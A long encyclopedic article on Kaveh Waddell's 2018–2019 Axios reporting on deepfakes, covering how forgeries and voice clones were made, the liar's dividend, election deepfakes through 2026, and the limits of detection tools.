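# Kaveh Waddell's Axios reporting on deepfakes and synthetic media, 2018 to 2020

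## Waddell's articles and the technology they described

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording in which machine learning makes a person seem to say or do something they did not. Synthetic media is a broader term for any media that AI generates or alters, whether or not its maker intends to deceive. In *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, the computer scientist Siwei Lyu (2019) traced the word "deepfake" to late 2017, when a Reddit account of that name began posting pornographic videos with swapped faces. Henry Ajder of the detection company Deeptrace told MIT Sloan that the term had since spread to older kinds of synthetic media and to realistic still images of people who do not exist.

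Between July 2018 and November 2019, the American news site Axios ran at least sixteen short articles on deepfakes and synthetic media, most or all of them by Kaveh Waddell. He covered AI, robotics and other emerging technology from San Francisco for the Axios Future newsletter, according to the speaker notes for the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Deepfake Conference Panel II*. Before that, he had reported on privacy and surveillance for The Atlantic and on technology policy for National Journal, and worked as a foreign correspondent in Beirut.

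### How people made deepfakes in 2018 and 2019

According to Axios' July 2018 article *The impending war over deepfakes*, most of the software in circulation either put one person's face on another's body or made someone appear to say things they had never said.

A typical face-swapping program started with many pictures of two people, say an actor and a politician. It trained one neural network, the encoder, to reduce a picture of either face to a short list of numbers that captured pose, expression and lighting. Two more networks, the decoders, learned to rebuild a face from those numbers, one for the actor and one for the politician. The user then ran a frame of the actor through the encoder and passed the numbers to the politician's decoder, which drew the politician's face with the actor's expression. The program repeated this for every frame and blended each new face into the footage.

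In lip syncing, a network learned from existing footage which mouth shapes went with which sounds, then drew a new mouth to match a new soundtrack, leaving most of the picture unchanged. In what Lyu called head puppetry, video of one person's head controlled a synthetic version of another person's, so that the second person appeared to behave as the first did.

Many of the most realistic results came from a training method called the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which KQED's *AI is making it more difficult than ever to spot a fake video* explained as a contest between two algorithms. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and scores how likely each one is to be real. Training uses the discriminator's mistakes to make it stricter and its successes to make the generator's next attempt harder to catch, so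 nobody has to specify what makes a face convincing. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator does no better than chance. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, gave the same account in WHYY's *Deepfakes*, where he called the two networks "a synthesizer" and "a detector" and stressed that the machines did nearly all the work.

Waddell described two methods of faking a voice in the Axios Future newsletter of 2 April 2019. Modulation changes the quality of a recorded voice until it resembles someone else's. Synthesis produces any phrase the user types in a chosen person's voice. Pindrop, an Atlanta company that sells voice authentication to banks and insurers, had built a synthetic Ellen DeGeneres voice from long recordings, mostly of her reading her own audiobooks, and improved it until its own system could no longer distinguish the imitation from the original. Waddell could still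 tell that this voice and several others were synthetic because of their robotic pace, although they captured the speakers' idiosyncrasies.

Access to the tools differed by medium. Anyone could download free software for making deepfake videos and use it without understanding the machine learning behind it. Waddell wrote in the newsletter of 4 June 2019 that this required some technical savvy and a decent computer, and that the most convincing videos took extra effort. Knowable Magazine reported that hobbyists had filled YouTube with lifelike spoofs of figures such as Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin. Waddell wrote in April 2019 that good synthetic audio was still limited to startups, large technology companies and university labs.

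Waddell used the word "deepfake" loosely. In January 2019 he called deepfakes "digitally forged videos that can be impossible to detect". In February he extended the term to machine-written text. By May he was defining deepfakes as videos, audio and photos "that are altered or generated by AI", and using "synthetic media" as another name for them. In early July he described them as "digitally manipulated videos", which would include ordinary edits made without AI. Warnings about deepfakes in different articles may therefore refer to different things.

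### The articles, July 2018 to November 2019

Axios often gave a piece one headline in the newsletter and another on the web. The dates below are those of the version listed.

- 22 July 2018, *The impending war over deepfakes*: researchers try to build software that spots forgeries.
- 30 January 2019, *A move against deepfakes*: Congress and several states consider the first bills.
- 14 February 2019, *A certificate of authenticity against deepfakes*: the startup Amber Video pitches a way to prove that body-camera footage is unaltered.
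- 15 February 2019, *Deepfakes go bigger*: a text generator from OpenAI raises the prospect of fake news on an industrial scale.
- 2 April 2019, *AI voice impersonators*: fake voices lag behind fake video, which gives defenders some time.
- 1 May 2019, *Deepfakes for good*: startups look for a legitimate trade in synthetic media.
- 4 June 2019, *The 2020 campaigns aren't ready for deepfakes*: presidential campaigns have made few preparations.
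- 12 June 2019, *Big Tech's timid deepfake defense*: social media companies avoid ruling on whether a clip is true.
- 3 July 2019, *The new business around disinformation*: consultants sell campaigns protection of very uneven quality.
- 12 July 2019, *A digital breadcrumb trail for deepfakes*: three startups want to verify pictures at the moment of capture.
- 19 July 2019, *The coming deepfakes threat to businesses*: criminals imitate chief executives' voices.
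- 14 September 2019, *Welcome to our new synthetic realities*: invented worlds of many kinds mix with ordinary life.
- 28 September 2019, *Revenge of the deepfake detectives*: the AI company Dessa releases a free detector for fake audio.
- 12 October 2019, *The deepfake threat to evidence*: jurors may come to distrust genuine recordings.
- 19 October 2019, *The roots of the deepfake threat*: the trouble starts with platforms and a law of 1996.
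- 9 November 2019, *Philosophers tackle deepfakes*: video may lose its standing as proof.

Waddell's authorship is better documented for some of these articles than for others. Until the summer of 2019, the newsletter marked his items "Kaveh reports" or "Kaveh writes". The issue of 11 June 2019 did so for the piece on social media companies, which appeared on the web the next day. A repost of the July article, *The coming deepfakes threat to businesses* (2019), credits Waddell and his Axios colleague Jennifer Kingson.

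In September the newsletter went to two issues a week, and Waddell wrote the Saturday issues, which identify their writer only as "I". In the issue of 19 October the writer mentions having argued a point on a panel at a Notre Dame conference the day before, and the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center lists Waddell as the only Axios journalist on the panel on national security and democracy. The same issue refers to an article "earlier this year" on machine-written text, which was his. Waddell therefore wrote the lead item of Saturday 14 September, and he probably wrote the piece on courtroom evidence, which also came out on a Saturday.

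The evidence that Waddell wrote three other articles, dated 22 July 2018, 14 February 2019 and 12 July 2019, is circumstantial. The two from 2019 use a favorite image, the "breadcrumb trail", that also appears in the article on businesses he signed on 19 July. Little besides its subject links the 2018 article to him.

Searches found no deepfake article from 2020 under Waddell's name. When Axios returned to the subject before that year's presidential election, Ashley Gold wrote the article, *Tech's ever-growing deepfake problem*.

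### What the Axios format does to a caveat

Axios calls its house style Smart Brevity and prints a word count at the top of the newsletter. The issue of 4 June 2019 came to 1,015 words. An article opens with a sentence or two, usually followed by a paragraph labelled "Why it matters", and then bullets under labels such as "The big picture" and "What's next". Qualifications are labelled "But, but, but", "Yes, but" or "Reality check".

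This arrangement includes caveats but usually places them late. Waddell's January 2019 article on the first deepfake bills opens with the premise that "Everyone agrees on the danger". A civil-liberties lawyer's worry that a federal crime could hamper parody comes near the end, under "But, but, but", followed by the admission, under "Reality check", that a law can do little once a forgery has spread. The full article gives a fair account, but readers who stopped after the opening would have seen only the consensus.

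The labels also don't always mark a caveat. In the web version of the June article about platforms, "But, but, but" introduces the main accusation, that the companies are reluctant to judge for themselves whether a clip is true. The newsletter version has the same sentence without the label, and calls the companies' defence "untenable" where the web headline uses "timid".

More is lost when Axios shortens an article for another newsletter. In the 3 July article on disinformation consultants, deepfakes are one threat in a longer list, and the Democratic National Committee advises campaigns that free or cheap services can do a lot. An unnamed consultant goes further and says campaigns that buy the expensive products are spending money on information they "fundamentally cannot act on". Axios AM, the site's morning newsletter, ran a shorter version the same day under the headline "Why the 2020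 campaigns are vulnerable to deepfakes". It kept one adviser's complaint about "snake oil" but left out the committee's advice and the consultant's remark.

The newsletter of 19 July 2019 reported that voice-cloning fraud had hit at least three companies "according to Symantec", a cybersecurity firm, but the web article opens by stating without attribution that criminals are starting to use deepfakes to "steal millions from companies".

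An experiment by Waddell shows how recognisable the Axios format is. In February 2019 he gave OpenAI's text generator two sentences from a published Axios story and let it write the rest. Axios then added bullets and bold type in its own style. The generator invented a defence secretary's statement to the Senate and a link to a related story.

### Whom he relied on

Much of the expert comment comes from five people. Farid and Lyu develop ways of detecting forgeries, and both took part in the media forensics programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Farid was first at Dartmouth and later at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lyu was at the State University of New York at Albany. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, co-wrote a landmark legal article on deepfakes. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at the University of Miami, was president of the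 Cyber Civil Rights Initiative. Sam Gregory works for the human-rights nonprofit WITNESS.

Their views differed. Gregory kept raising people left out of the American election story, such as WhatsApp users in India and Brazil, or rural phone owners whose pictures would carry no badge of authenticity. But all five dealt with the harm in their professional work, and none was likely to tell a reporter that the problem was small.

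The commercial sources need more caution. The July article on businesses draws on Symantec, Pindrop, Deeptrace, ZeroFOX and New Knowledge, all of which sold or were developing defences against the threat they described. New Knowledge's chief operating officer told Axios, "If you're waiting for it to happen, you're already too late." The firm's services cost from $50,000 to "a couple million" dollars a year. Lisa Kaplan, whose Alethea Group advised campaigns on disinformation, warned in June that every campaign should expect to become a target. In July, Waddell described her firm as one of the high-end providers, and she called it "negligent" to go without such defences.

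Waddell generally said what these companies sold, and he printed their prices. He also noted that Dessa, which had made a fake voice of the podcaster Joe Rogan, stood to gain from its free detector because users had to install the company's own platform to run it. A commercial interest does not make a claim false, and some vendors made statements that went against their own interests. Symantec's Saurabh Shintre conceded that few tools worked, and Waddell reported that automatic detection was an "almost insurmountable" challenge. Deeptrace, which sold detection, found that pornography accounted for almost all deepfakes so far, which is at odds with the emphasis on elections. Claims are most doubtful where a vendor is the only source, as Symantec is for the three defrauded companies and Pindrop is for a rise in sophisticated audio attacks.

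On 15 August 2019 Axios's security newsletter, Codebook, ran "Why the deepfakes threat is shallow", in which security experts said that deepfakes offered propagandists little advantage over the simpler disinformation they were likely to use. Two months earlier Waddell had written that experts "almost universally" expected more sophisticated forgeries to come. Both reports can be true, since a technique may improve without becoming the one that propagandists choose. But someone who read only Axios Future would have read much less often about whether propagandists would choose deepfakes than about whether the technology would improve.

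### *Welcome to our new synthetic realities*

Waddell stated his theme most broadly in the issue of 14 September 2019, in a piece that had little to do with forgery itself. He argued that made-up stories, once a diversion for the end of the day, now compete with facts in the rest of life. He called the result "synthetic realities", meaning lifelike parallel worlds that new technology makes possible and that shape how people understand one another. He thought the boundary between fact and fiction was blurring, and that disputes over whose reality was real were already derailing politics.

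He gave four kinds of example. Games such as Fortnite had become gathering places with their own rules, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had just invested $16.5 million in Singularity 6, maker of a "virtual society" game. Face filters on Snapchat and Instagram were an early hint of a time when people would see the world through a layer of digital information. On social media, filter bubbles hardened opinions, recommendation algorithms radicalised users and trolls spread disinformation. Deepfakes were a new tool for inventing convincing realities.

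Waddell acknowledged that these technologies could enrich art and human relationships, but he based his warning on a comparison to social media, which people had also welcomed enthusiastically. Justin Hendrix, director of the NYC Media Lab, said of the harm the platforms' algorithms did, "We were blindsided." Hendrix led a group of engineers, lawyers and investors that met quarterly to discuss synthetic media. He believed that people were already living in synthetic realities, in what felt to them like "a perpetual state of conflict".

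The rest of the article recounts Waddell's visits around New York. At Betaworks, a venture capital firm that had run an incubator for synthetic-media startups, he heard about AI-generated music, stock photographs and pop stars. Matt Hartman, a partner there, told him that people did not limit their virtual appearance to what is physically possible. At a Verizon 5G lab, Waddell saw a slime-green room that could quickly turn a person standing inside it into a 3D model ready for animation. He noted that such a model could be used in a film, a game or a fake sex tape. At New York University he met Paul Barrett, whose new report on threats to the 2020 election included the possibility that someone would use social media to trick people into gathering and clashing in the street. Waddell also saw the slogan "Don't let reality ruin your life" painted overhead as he cycled over the Williamsburg Bridge.

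The argument is thin. Waddell applies the word "synthetic" to a shooting game, a camera filter, a partisan news feed and a forged video, although people playing a game know it is invented, unlike people fooled by a forged video. He relies mostly on an analogy with social media and offers no measurement of whether anyone had become worse at telling fact from fiction. The essay does explain why his coverage extended so far beyond fake videos of politicians, to courtrooms, voice clones and machine-written prose. He saw them all as parts of one change. He closed by predicting that synthetic realities would become more engaging and that his readers would spend more time in them, "whether you know it or not".

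## Forged video, cheap edits and the denial of real recordings

Waddell's article of 4 June 2019 on the presidential campaigns contains three warnings, any of which could be true without the others. A forged video could make voters believe a candidate had said something vile. A crude edit, made without AI, could do the same damage. And a candidate caught on a genuine recording could call it fake.

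### How campaigns prepared

Axios contacted all 24 Democratic presidential campaigns and those of President Trump and his Republican challenger, William Weld. Nine Democratic campaigns and Trump's replied, and none of these could point to a specific step it had taken against deepfakes.

Several Democratic campaigns told Waddell they relied on the Democratic National Committee. The committee regularly emailed campaigns tips, the only concrete measure he found, but said the job was ultimately theirs. The Republican National Committee said it did not usually work with campaigns on cybersecurity. Julián Castro's campaign named the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The department referred Axios to the FBI, which said it investigates all types of foreign threats. Tulsi Gabbard wanted the media to play "a major role", and an aide to another Democrat named the social media platforms. A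 Trump campaign official claimed "constant vigilance" and complained about how the media treated the president.

Sixteen campaigns did not answer. They may have had no plan, or preferred not to describe one to a reporter 17 months before the vote. The consultants who told Waddell that campaigns weren't serious also made their living from this kind of work. Waddell was suitably careful in writing that the campaigns "appear to have done little".

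Experts told Waddell that a campaign should have a rapid-response plan, have contacts at the social media companies and film its own candidate constantly, so it could show when someone had altered a clip. Three months later, Charlet and Citron (2019) wrote in *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes* that it was only a matter of time before manipulated or fabricated material of a major 2020 candidate appeared.

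Politicians gave much the same answers in 2025. More than a dozen members of Congress from both parties told reporters for NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren't Prepared* that they had no emergency plan for deepfakes. Representative Tim Burchett, whose office had already found harmless fakes of him online, said he had no protocol "whatsoever" and expected to "get popped on something". Senator Amy Klobuchar, the target of a vulgar deepfake earlier that year, called for a ban on deepfakes of candidates but did not answer a question about her own office's plans. The advice had barely changed either. Matt Hodges of DigiDems, which finds technical staff for Democratic campaigns, recommended having contacts at the platforms and a channel to get verified material to voters quickly. Members of Congress run smaller operations than presidential candidates, so the two sets of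 interviews are only roughly comparable.

In 2019 Waddell treated campaigns as the likely victims of forgery, but some have since made forgeries themselves. Republicans found AI-generated ads cheaper and easier to make than ordinary commercials, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Some operatives advised against deepfakes because they thought most voters could now tell what was real and would think worse of a campaign that tried to fool them.

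That confidence is only partly justified. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments by Christopher Lucas and his colleagues in which the share of people who correctly identified a deepfake ranged from 21% to 89%, depending on the clip. The hardest to identify showed Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, and the easiest showed Trump announcing his resignation before the election. People were more likely to doubt a clip when the scene was more sensational. Waddell's example of a candidate using a racial slur is towards the sensational end.

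PsyPost reported an experiment in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among people who realized the videos were fake. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the reputations. The bad feeling had largely faded by the end of the week, so this effect would be useful only in the last days of a campaign.

### The Pelosi video and the case for shallowfakes

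A shallowfake, or cheapfake, is misleading media made without AI, by slowing, cutting or relabelling real footage. The best-known American example appeared less than two weeks before Waddell published his survey.

On 23 May 2019, footage of a speech by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, began to circulate on Facebook. Someone had slowed it down so that she seemed drunk or unwell. The Washington Post published a warning the same day. *About That Pelosi Video* (Chesney, Citron and Jurecic, 2019) recounts that hours later Trump's adviser Rudy Giuliani tweeted a link to one of the videos and called Pelosi's speech pattern "bizarre". He later deleted the tweet. That evening Trump tweeted, and left up, a different video, first broadcast on Fox's *Lou Dobbs Tonight*, in which choppy cuts made her appear to stammer.

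The Facebook version had millions of views within a week, although the company had reduced its distribution and attached a fact-checkers' note. Some of those viewers came because of the controversy. Biz Stone, a co-founder of Twitter, said that only 300 people had watched the video on Twitter before news organizations began reporting on it. View counts don't show how many people thought the clip was real, or thought less of Pelosi afterwards.

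Waddell called the clip "just a taste of what could lie ahead" and "a wakeup call", although making it had not required AI. The clip is good evidence that a crude edit can spread, but it does little to suggest that deepfakes were about to matter, since the simpler method had worked. Waddell partly conceded this when he wrote that a basic alteration "will do the trick, too".

Chesney and colleagues thought people readily believe a fake that confirms what they already think. The security writer Bruce Schneier went further in February 2025, arguing that people share such clips to show which side they are on and care little whether they are true. If he is right, making fakes more realistic would not help a propagandist much.

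Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow*, the Codebook article of August 2019, had already made that argument. Nothing ties it to Waddell, so a colleague presumably wrote it. Camille François of Graphika, a firm that analysed Russian disinformation for the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that well-funded campaigns "don't do fake stuff" because it is inefficient, and that they steal or reuse divisive material instead. She gave the example of denying a chemical attack by posting a photograph of the site taken before the attack. Such a picture is cheap, needs no technical skill and will pass any test for digital manipulation, because nobody has altered it. Darren Linvill of Clemson University expected deepfakes to be "less of a problem than funny memes".

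The Codebook article was weaker on detection. It assured readers that computers could spot deepfakes even where people couldn't, and its main source worked for ZeroFOX, which had announced a deepfake detection service the week before. Its argument about effort was better, but it held only as long as making a good forgery took more trouble than mislabelling an old photograph. Waddell, who expected the tools to improve, was closer to right on that point in the long run, but the Codebook article was closer to what happened in 2020.

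### The liar's dividend

In their 2019 California Law Review article *Deep Fakes*, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the third danger, the denial of real recordings.

1. Some of the most dangerous lies are denials. A person whom real evidence incriminates gains if the public doubts that evidence.
2. As deepfakes spread and people hear warnings about them, more of the public learns that anyone might fake a convincing recording.
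3. This knowledge makes people readier to doubt recordings in general, and they can doubt a genuine one as easily as a forged one.
4. Someone caught on a genuine recording can therefore call it a deepfake and find more people willing to believe it.

Chesney and Citron called the benefit of falsely denying a real recording the liar's dividend, and concluded that it grows in proportion to success in teaching the public about deepfakes. They expected it to grow further because people already distrust the news and tend to believe what suits them. They also described a riskier tactic, in which the accused fabricates a recording that contradicts the charge.

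In his June 2019 article, Waddell described the effect without using their term for it, writing that abundant fakery could give candidates cover "to call baloney" on a real clip. The Axios article of July 2018, which he may have written, had warned that people might stop trusting video or audio evidence altogether. Neither article mentions that warnings about deepfakes in the press help create the doubt that liars exploit, which is the most awkward point for a journalist to make. Chesney, Citron and Jurecic acknowledged this risk when they advised campaigns to educate voters about fakes, but thought the education worthwhile anyway.

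Many specialists shared this worry. Aviv Ovadya, who studied disinformation, told MIT Technology Review that it had been his biggest concern from the start. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, one of Waddell's regular sources, gave the same magazine an example from Brazil, where activists feared that a video of a police officer killing a civilian would no longer be enough to start an investigation.

### What warnings do to viewers

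Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested whether warnings about deepfakes make people doubt videos, using two online experiments with Americans in 2020. For the first experiment, they hired an actor to play a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. About 1,400 people watched either the original video of his speech or a face-swapped version. Half also saw a notice above the clip warning that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

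The notice did not help viewers tell the deepfake from the real speech. On a seven-point scale, it moved ratings of the deepfake 0.5 points towards fake and ratings of the real speech 0.73 points. The difference was small enough to be chance.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the promise was likely to surprise them. Of those who read the notice, a true statement about deepfakes, 34.6% said the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. The notice also caused a drop of 14.1 percentage points in the share who correctly said that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

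Warnings can therefore make people doubt real footage, but it is harder to say how far this applies to Waddell's articles. Participants read a one-paragraph alarmist warning directly above a video and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas a newsletter reader might come across a doubtful clip weeks later, having also read the caveats. The researchers claimed only that alarmist messages of the sort common in the press can have this effect, not that all information about deepfakes does. Their rough search of five popular American news sites found words such as "threat" or "danger" in 62.5% of articles mentioning deepfakes. Several of Waddell's headlines would have matched that search. In the reputation experiment, by contrast, media-literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect, according to PsyPost.

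### Whether the liar profits

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022 to test whether politicians can turn public doubt into support by calling a true story fake. Each participant learned of a real scandal over an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party and none still active. Some participants saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented reply that dismissed the story as fake, either by stressing how hard it had become to know what was true or by accusing opponents of a smear. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

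In two of the experiments, some people read about the scandal and others saw it on video. The table shows the gain in support compared with saying nothing, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Experiment | Politician's reply | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|---|
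| February 2021 | Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | No significant gain |
| February 2021 | Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | No significant gain |
| November 2022 | Nobody can know what is true | 0.24 | No significant gain |
| November 2022 | Opponents are behind it | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim of fakery.

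The lie therefore helped politicians most against written reports, where no deepfake was in question. People may trust video more. The wording may also have contributed, because the politician in the text version only had to deny a story, while the one in the video version had to allege that somebody had forged the recording. The lie helped against video only in the later experiment, by which time the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had dropped from 22% to 8%. This fits Chesney and Citron's prediction that awareness of deepfakes increases the liar's dividend. But the later experiment also took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high.

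Another of the five experiments provides stronger evidence against the theory. Calling a written story fake earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologizing, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could have been due to chance. Politicians were denying things long before deepfakes existed, and calling a story fake may add little to a plain denial. The researchers also found some evidence that a fact-check could remove the gain in support.

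Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it too early to conclude that video was safe from false claims of fakery. In early 2024 they showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Unlike the Pelosi clip, which had been altered, this footage was genuine. Participants who read a false claim that it was a deepfake rated the politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology. The false claim also made people more inclined to think the footage had been manipulated.

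These differences are large, but the comparison favors the lie. No participant saw a politician stay silent or simply deny being drunk, so part of the gap may be due to the harm done by confessing. Only about a sixth of the effect came from a stronger belief that the video was fake. Participants also knew little about either politician, which probably helped the liar. Together with the American results, the experiment suggests that falsely calling a real video a deepfake can work in some conditions, but it doesn't show that this works better than an ordinary lie.

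### Elections from 2020 to 2026

The flood of forged videos that Waddell's experts had predicted for 2020 did not come. A month before the vote, WRVO's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020) carried NPR's explanation that simpler deceptions still worked well enough. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) later said that the election was full of fakery but that deepfakes had not influenced it. The fakery included shallowfakes, such as one of Joe Biden made and shared by the office of Steve Scalise, a senior House Republican.

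In January 2021, two months after the election, Trump posted a video in which he conceded defeat. Ternovski and colleagues noted that some of his own supporters suggested this real recording was a deepfake. No liar stood to gain from the doubt, since Trump wanted people to believe the video. Chesney and Citron had described liars who benefit by dismissing real recordings as fake. Trump had earlier come closer to that when he suggested in private that the authentic *Access Hollywood* audio of him was fake.

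In 2024, phone calls using a clone of Biden's voice discouraged New Hampshire voters from voting in the primary. The calls were plainly meant to deceive, though they were forged audio, not video. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and concluded that cheap fakes were far more common. A collection of known deepfakes can't show how many went unnoticed, but the finding matches what happened in 2020. Press critics had begun to say so as well. CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024) listed an Axios headline about an AI-generated Republican ad first among its examples of panic.

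The 2026 midterm elections had more AI-generated ads than earlier elections. By mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project had counted more than 220 ads with AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose it to viewers, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that the spending, by campaigns and their allies, was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. That multiple implies spending of no more than about $62,000 in 2024, so it reflects the low starting point as much as the growth. Some AI-generated ads were also obviously not real, such as a video-game spoof of Democratic Senate candidates in Michigan.

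Others were full deepfakes. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, recited social media posts that the real Talarico had written years before. The AI version also murmurs "So true" in approval of the posts. The Express Tribune (2026) noted that the words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner. Neither Waddell nor his sources had warned that a national party committee might release a deepfake under its own name.

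In October, Axios's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) described ads with defaced Bibles and a board game containing a "Death to America" card. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race, and NPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that the ads had failed to move voters. Talarico's win doesn't show that the ads lost him no votes, and Republicans lost at every level of the ballot for many reasons. Still, nobody has pointed to a race that deepfakes decided, even though the election had more political deepfakes than any before it in the United States.

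Foreign propagandists also used AI without forging video. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quoted Linvill, the Clemson researcher who had been more worried about memes in 2019, on how authentic the stories looked. These stories were closer to the machine-written news that had alarmed Waddell in February 2019 than to anything in his articles on video.

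False denials are harder to count than ads, and the evidence for them still consists of individual cases. In 2026, Poynter described a pattern in which politicians and even police officers deny what a recording shows, blame AI and move on. In one of its examples, which did not involve AI, Trump repeatedly confused Greenland with Iceland on camera, and when a reporter raised it, the White House press secretary answered, "No he didn't".

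## Detecting fakes, proving what is real, and cloned voices

A reliable test for forgery would expose fakes and settle cases in which someone calls a genuine recording fake. The July 2018 Axios article described several attempts to build such a test. Juston Moore, a data scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, said that AI might never catch every fake but that the "cat-and-mouse game" was worth playing.

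### Flaws that gave early fakes away

One test relied on blinking, which people do about 17 times a minute, for a fraction of a second each time. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, estimated that a photograph would catch someone mid-blink about 7.5% of the time, and people seldom post those pictures. Face-swapping programs therefore learned from faces with open eyes and produced people who rarely blinked.

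The researchers' software followed each eye from frame to frame and judged whether it was open. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on ten test videos. The researchers also made 49 deepfakes but did not report how many of these the software caught. People blink less when they read, as politicians on film often do, so the test could also make a real speech look suspect. Li and his colleagues conceded that a skilled forger could add blinks by using more training pictures or editing the video afterwards.

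Hany Farid preferred to look for physical errors, such as a face lit from a different direction than the rest of the scene. He thought a jury could follow this reasoning more easily than a neural network's output. But a generator trained on enough footage can get the lighting right without any built-in physics, and a forger can choose source clips with similar lighting.

The Los Alamos team measured compressibility, or how far a computer can shrink an image without losing information. Generated images contained less information than photographs because they repeated visual elements, though too subtly for the eye to notice. But better generators repeat elements less, and a forger can hide the repetition under random grain, which hardly compresses. Gfycat, a site for short looping videos, also checked whether a video was an earlier upload with a new face pasted on. This check didn't depend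 on flaws in the generated image, but it worked only if the site already had the original.

By January 2026, many of the visible flaws had disappeared. Lyu, who had helped devise the blinking test, wrote in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026) that new video models produced stable faces without the flicker or distortions around the eyes and jaw that had once been reliable evidence of a fake.

The alternative was to let software find its own clues in a large collection of examples. Facebook, Microsoft and several universities announced a contest for such detectors in September 2019, with $1 million in prizes. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reported that 2,114 people took part, training their entries on 115,000 videos made for the purpose. The best entry was right 82.56% of the time on the public test videos. Facebook then tested the entries on 10,000 videos that no contestant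 had seen, including clips from the internet. The winner scored 65.18% on these, while random guessing would have scored about 50%. It had ranked fourth on the public videos, and the runner-up had ranked 37th.

None of the top entries used traditional forensic clues such as the noise pattern of a camera's sensor. Gold's statement that the contest "only detected them 65% of the time" is slightly inaccurate, because the 65% counts correct verdicts on both real and fake videos.

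### Why a published detector can help forgers

Anyone with a copy of a detector can train a generator against it, much as the two halves of a GAN train against each other. The forger makes a fake, checks the detector's score, adjusts the generator to make the next fake look more genuine, and repeats. Having the detector's code lets the forger calculate which adjustments will help instead of guessing. The detector stays the same until its makers retrain it, and then the forger can start again.

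When Dessa released its free audio detector in September 2019, Ragavan Thurairatnam, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged to Axios that a determined troll might use it to make better fakes, but said the chance for others to build better detectors mattered more. Lyu, however, thought the code would help both sides, "but probably more for making better generators".

Lyu's objection applies mainly to forgers who can train a model, and most people who want a fake voice use someone else's product. Keeping a detector secret offers only partial protection, because a forger can keep submitting new versions to it until one passes. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how well the detector works.

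Defenders also deliberately pit fakes against detectors. Pindrop made its synthetic celebrity voices to train its defences, according to Axios' *An AI-generated Ellen DeGeneres voice is the future of deepfakes*. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a 2026 competition in which some teams imitated 16 speakers and others tried to detect the imitations. The organizers multiplied each imitation's score for quality by its score for evading the detectors.

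Researchers had already argued over publication in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the code of its text generator for fear that someone would use it to mass-produce fake news. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* quoted Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University, who called the decision "amazingly responsible", and reported that others called it a media stunt. The program was largely a scaled-up version of earlier work, so others could probably copy it cheaply. Sam Bowman of New York University argued that withholding it therefore slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run. OpenAI said it had raised the alarm because copying would be easy. Withholding the code could at most gain some time, and the Iranian operatives who planted fabricated news stories in 2026 used OpenAI's ChatGPT.

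### What an error rate of 0.22% means

Waddell was more hopeful about detecting fake audio than fake video. Axios' *Defending against audio deepfakes before it's too late*, from April 2019, quotes Lyu on a "rare opportunity" to develop detection before convincing fake voices arrived, which he expected within "a couple years". Pindrop was listening for sounds no human mouth could make, such as a jump from "Hello" to "Paul" so fast that the speaker would need "a 7-foot-tall neck". The article concludes that with audio "the defenders could actually keep up with the forgers", which Waddell did not expect with video.

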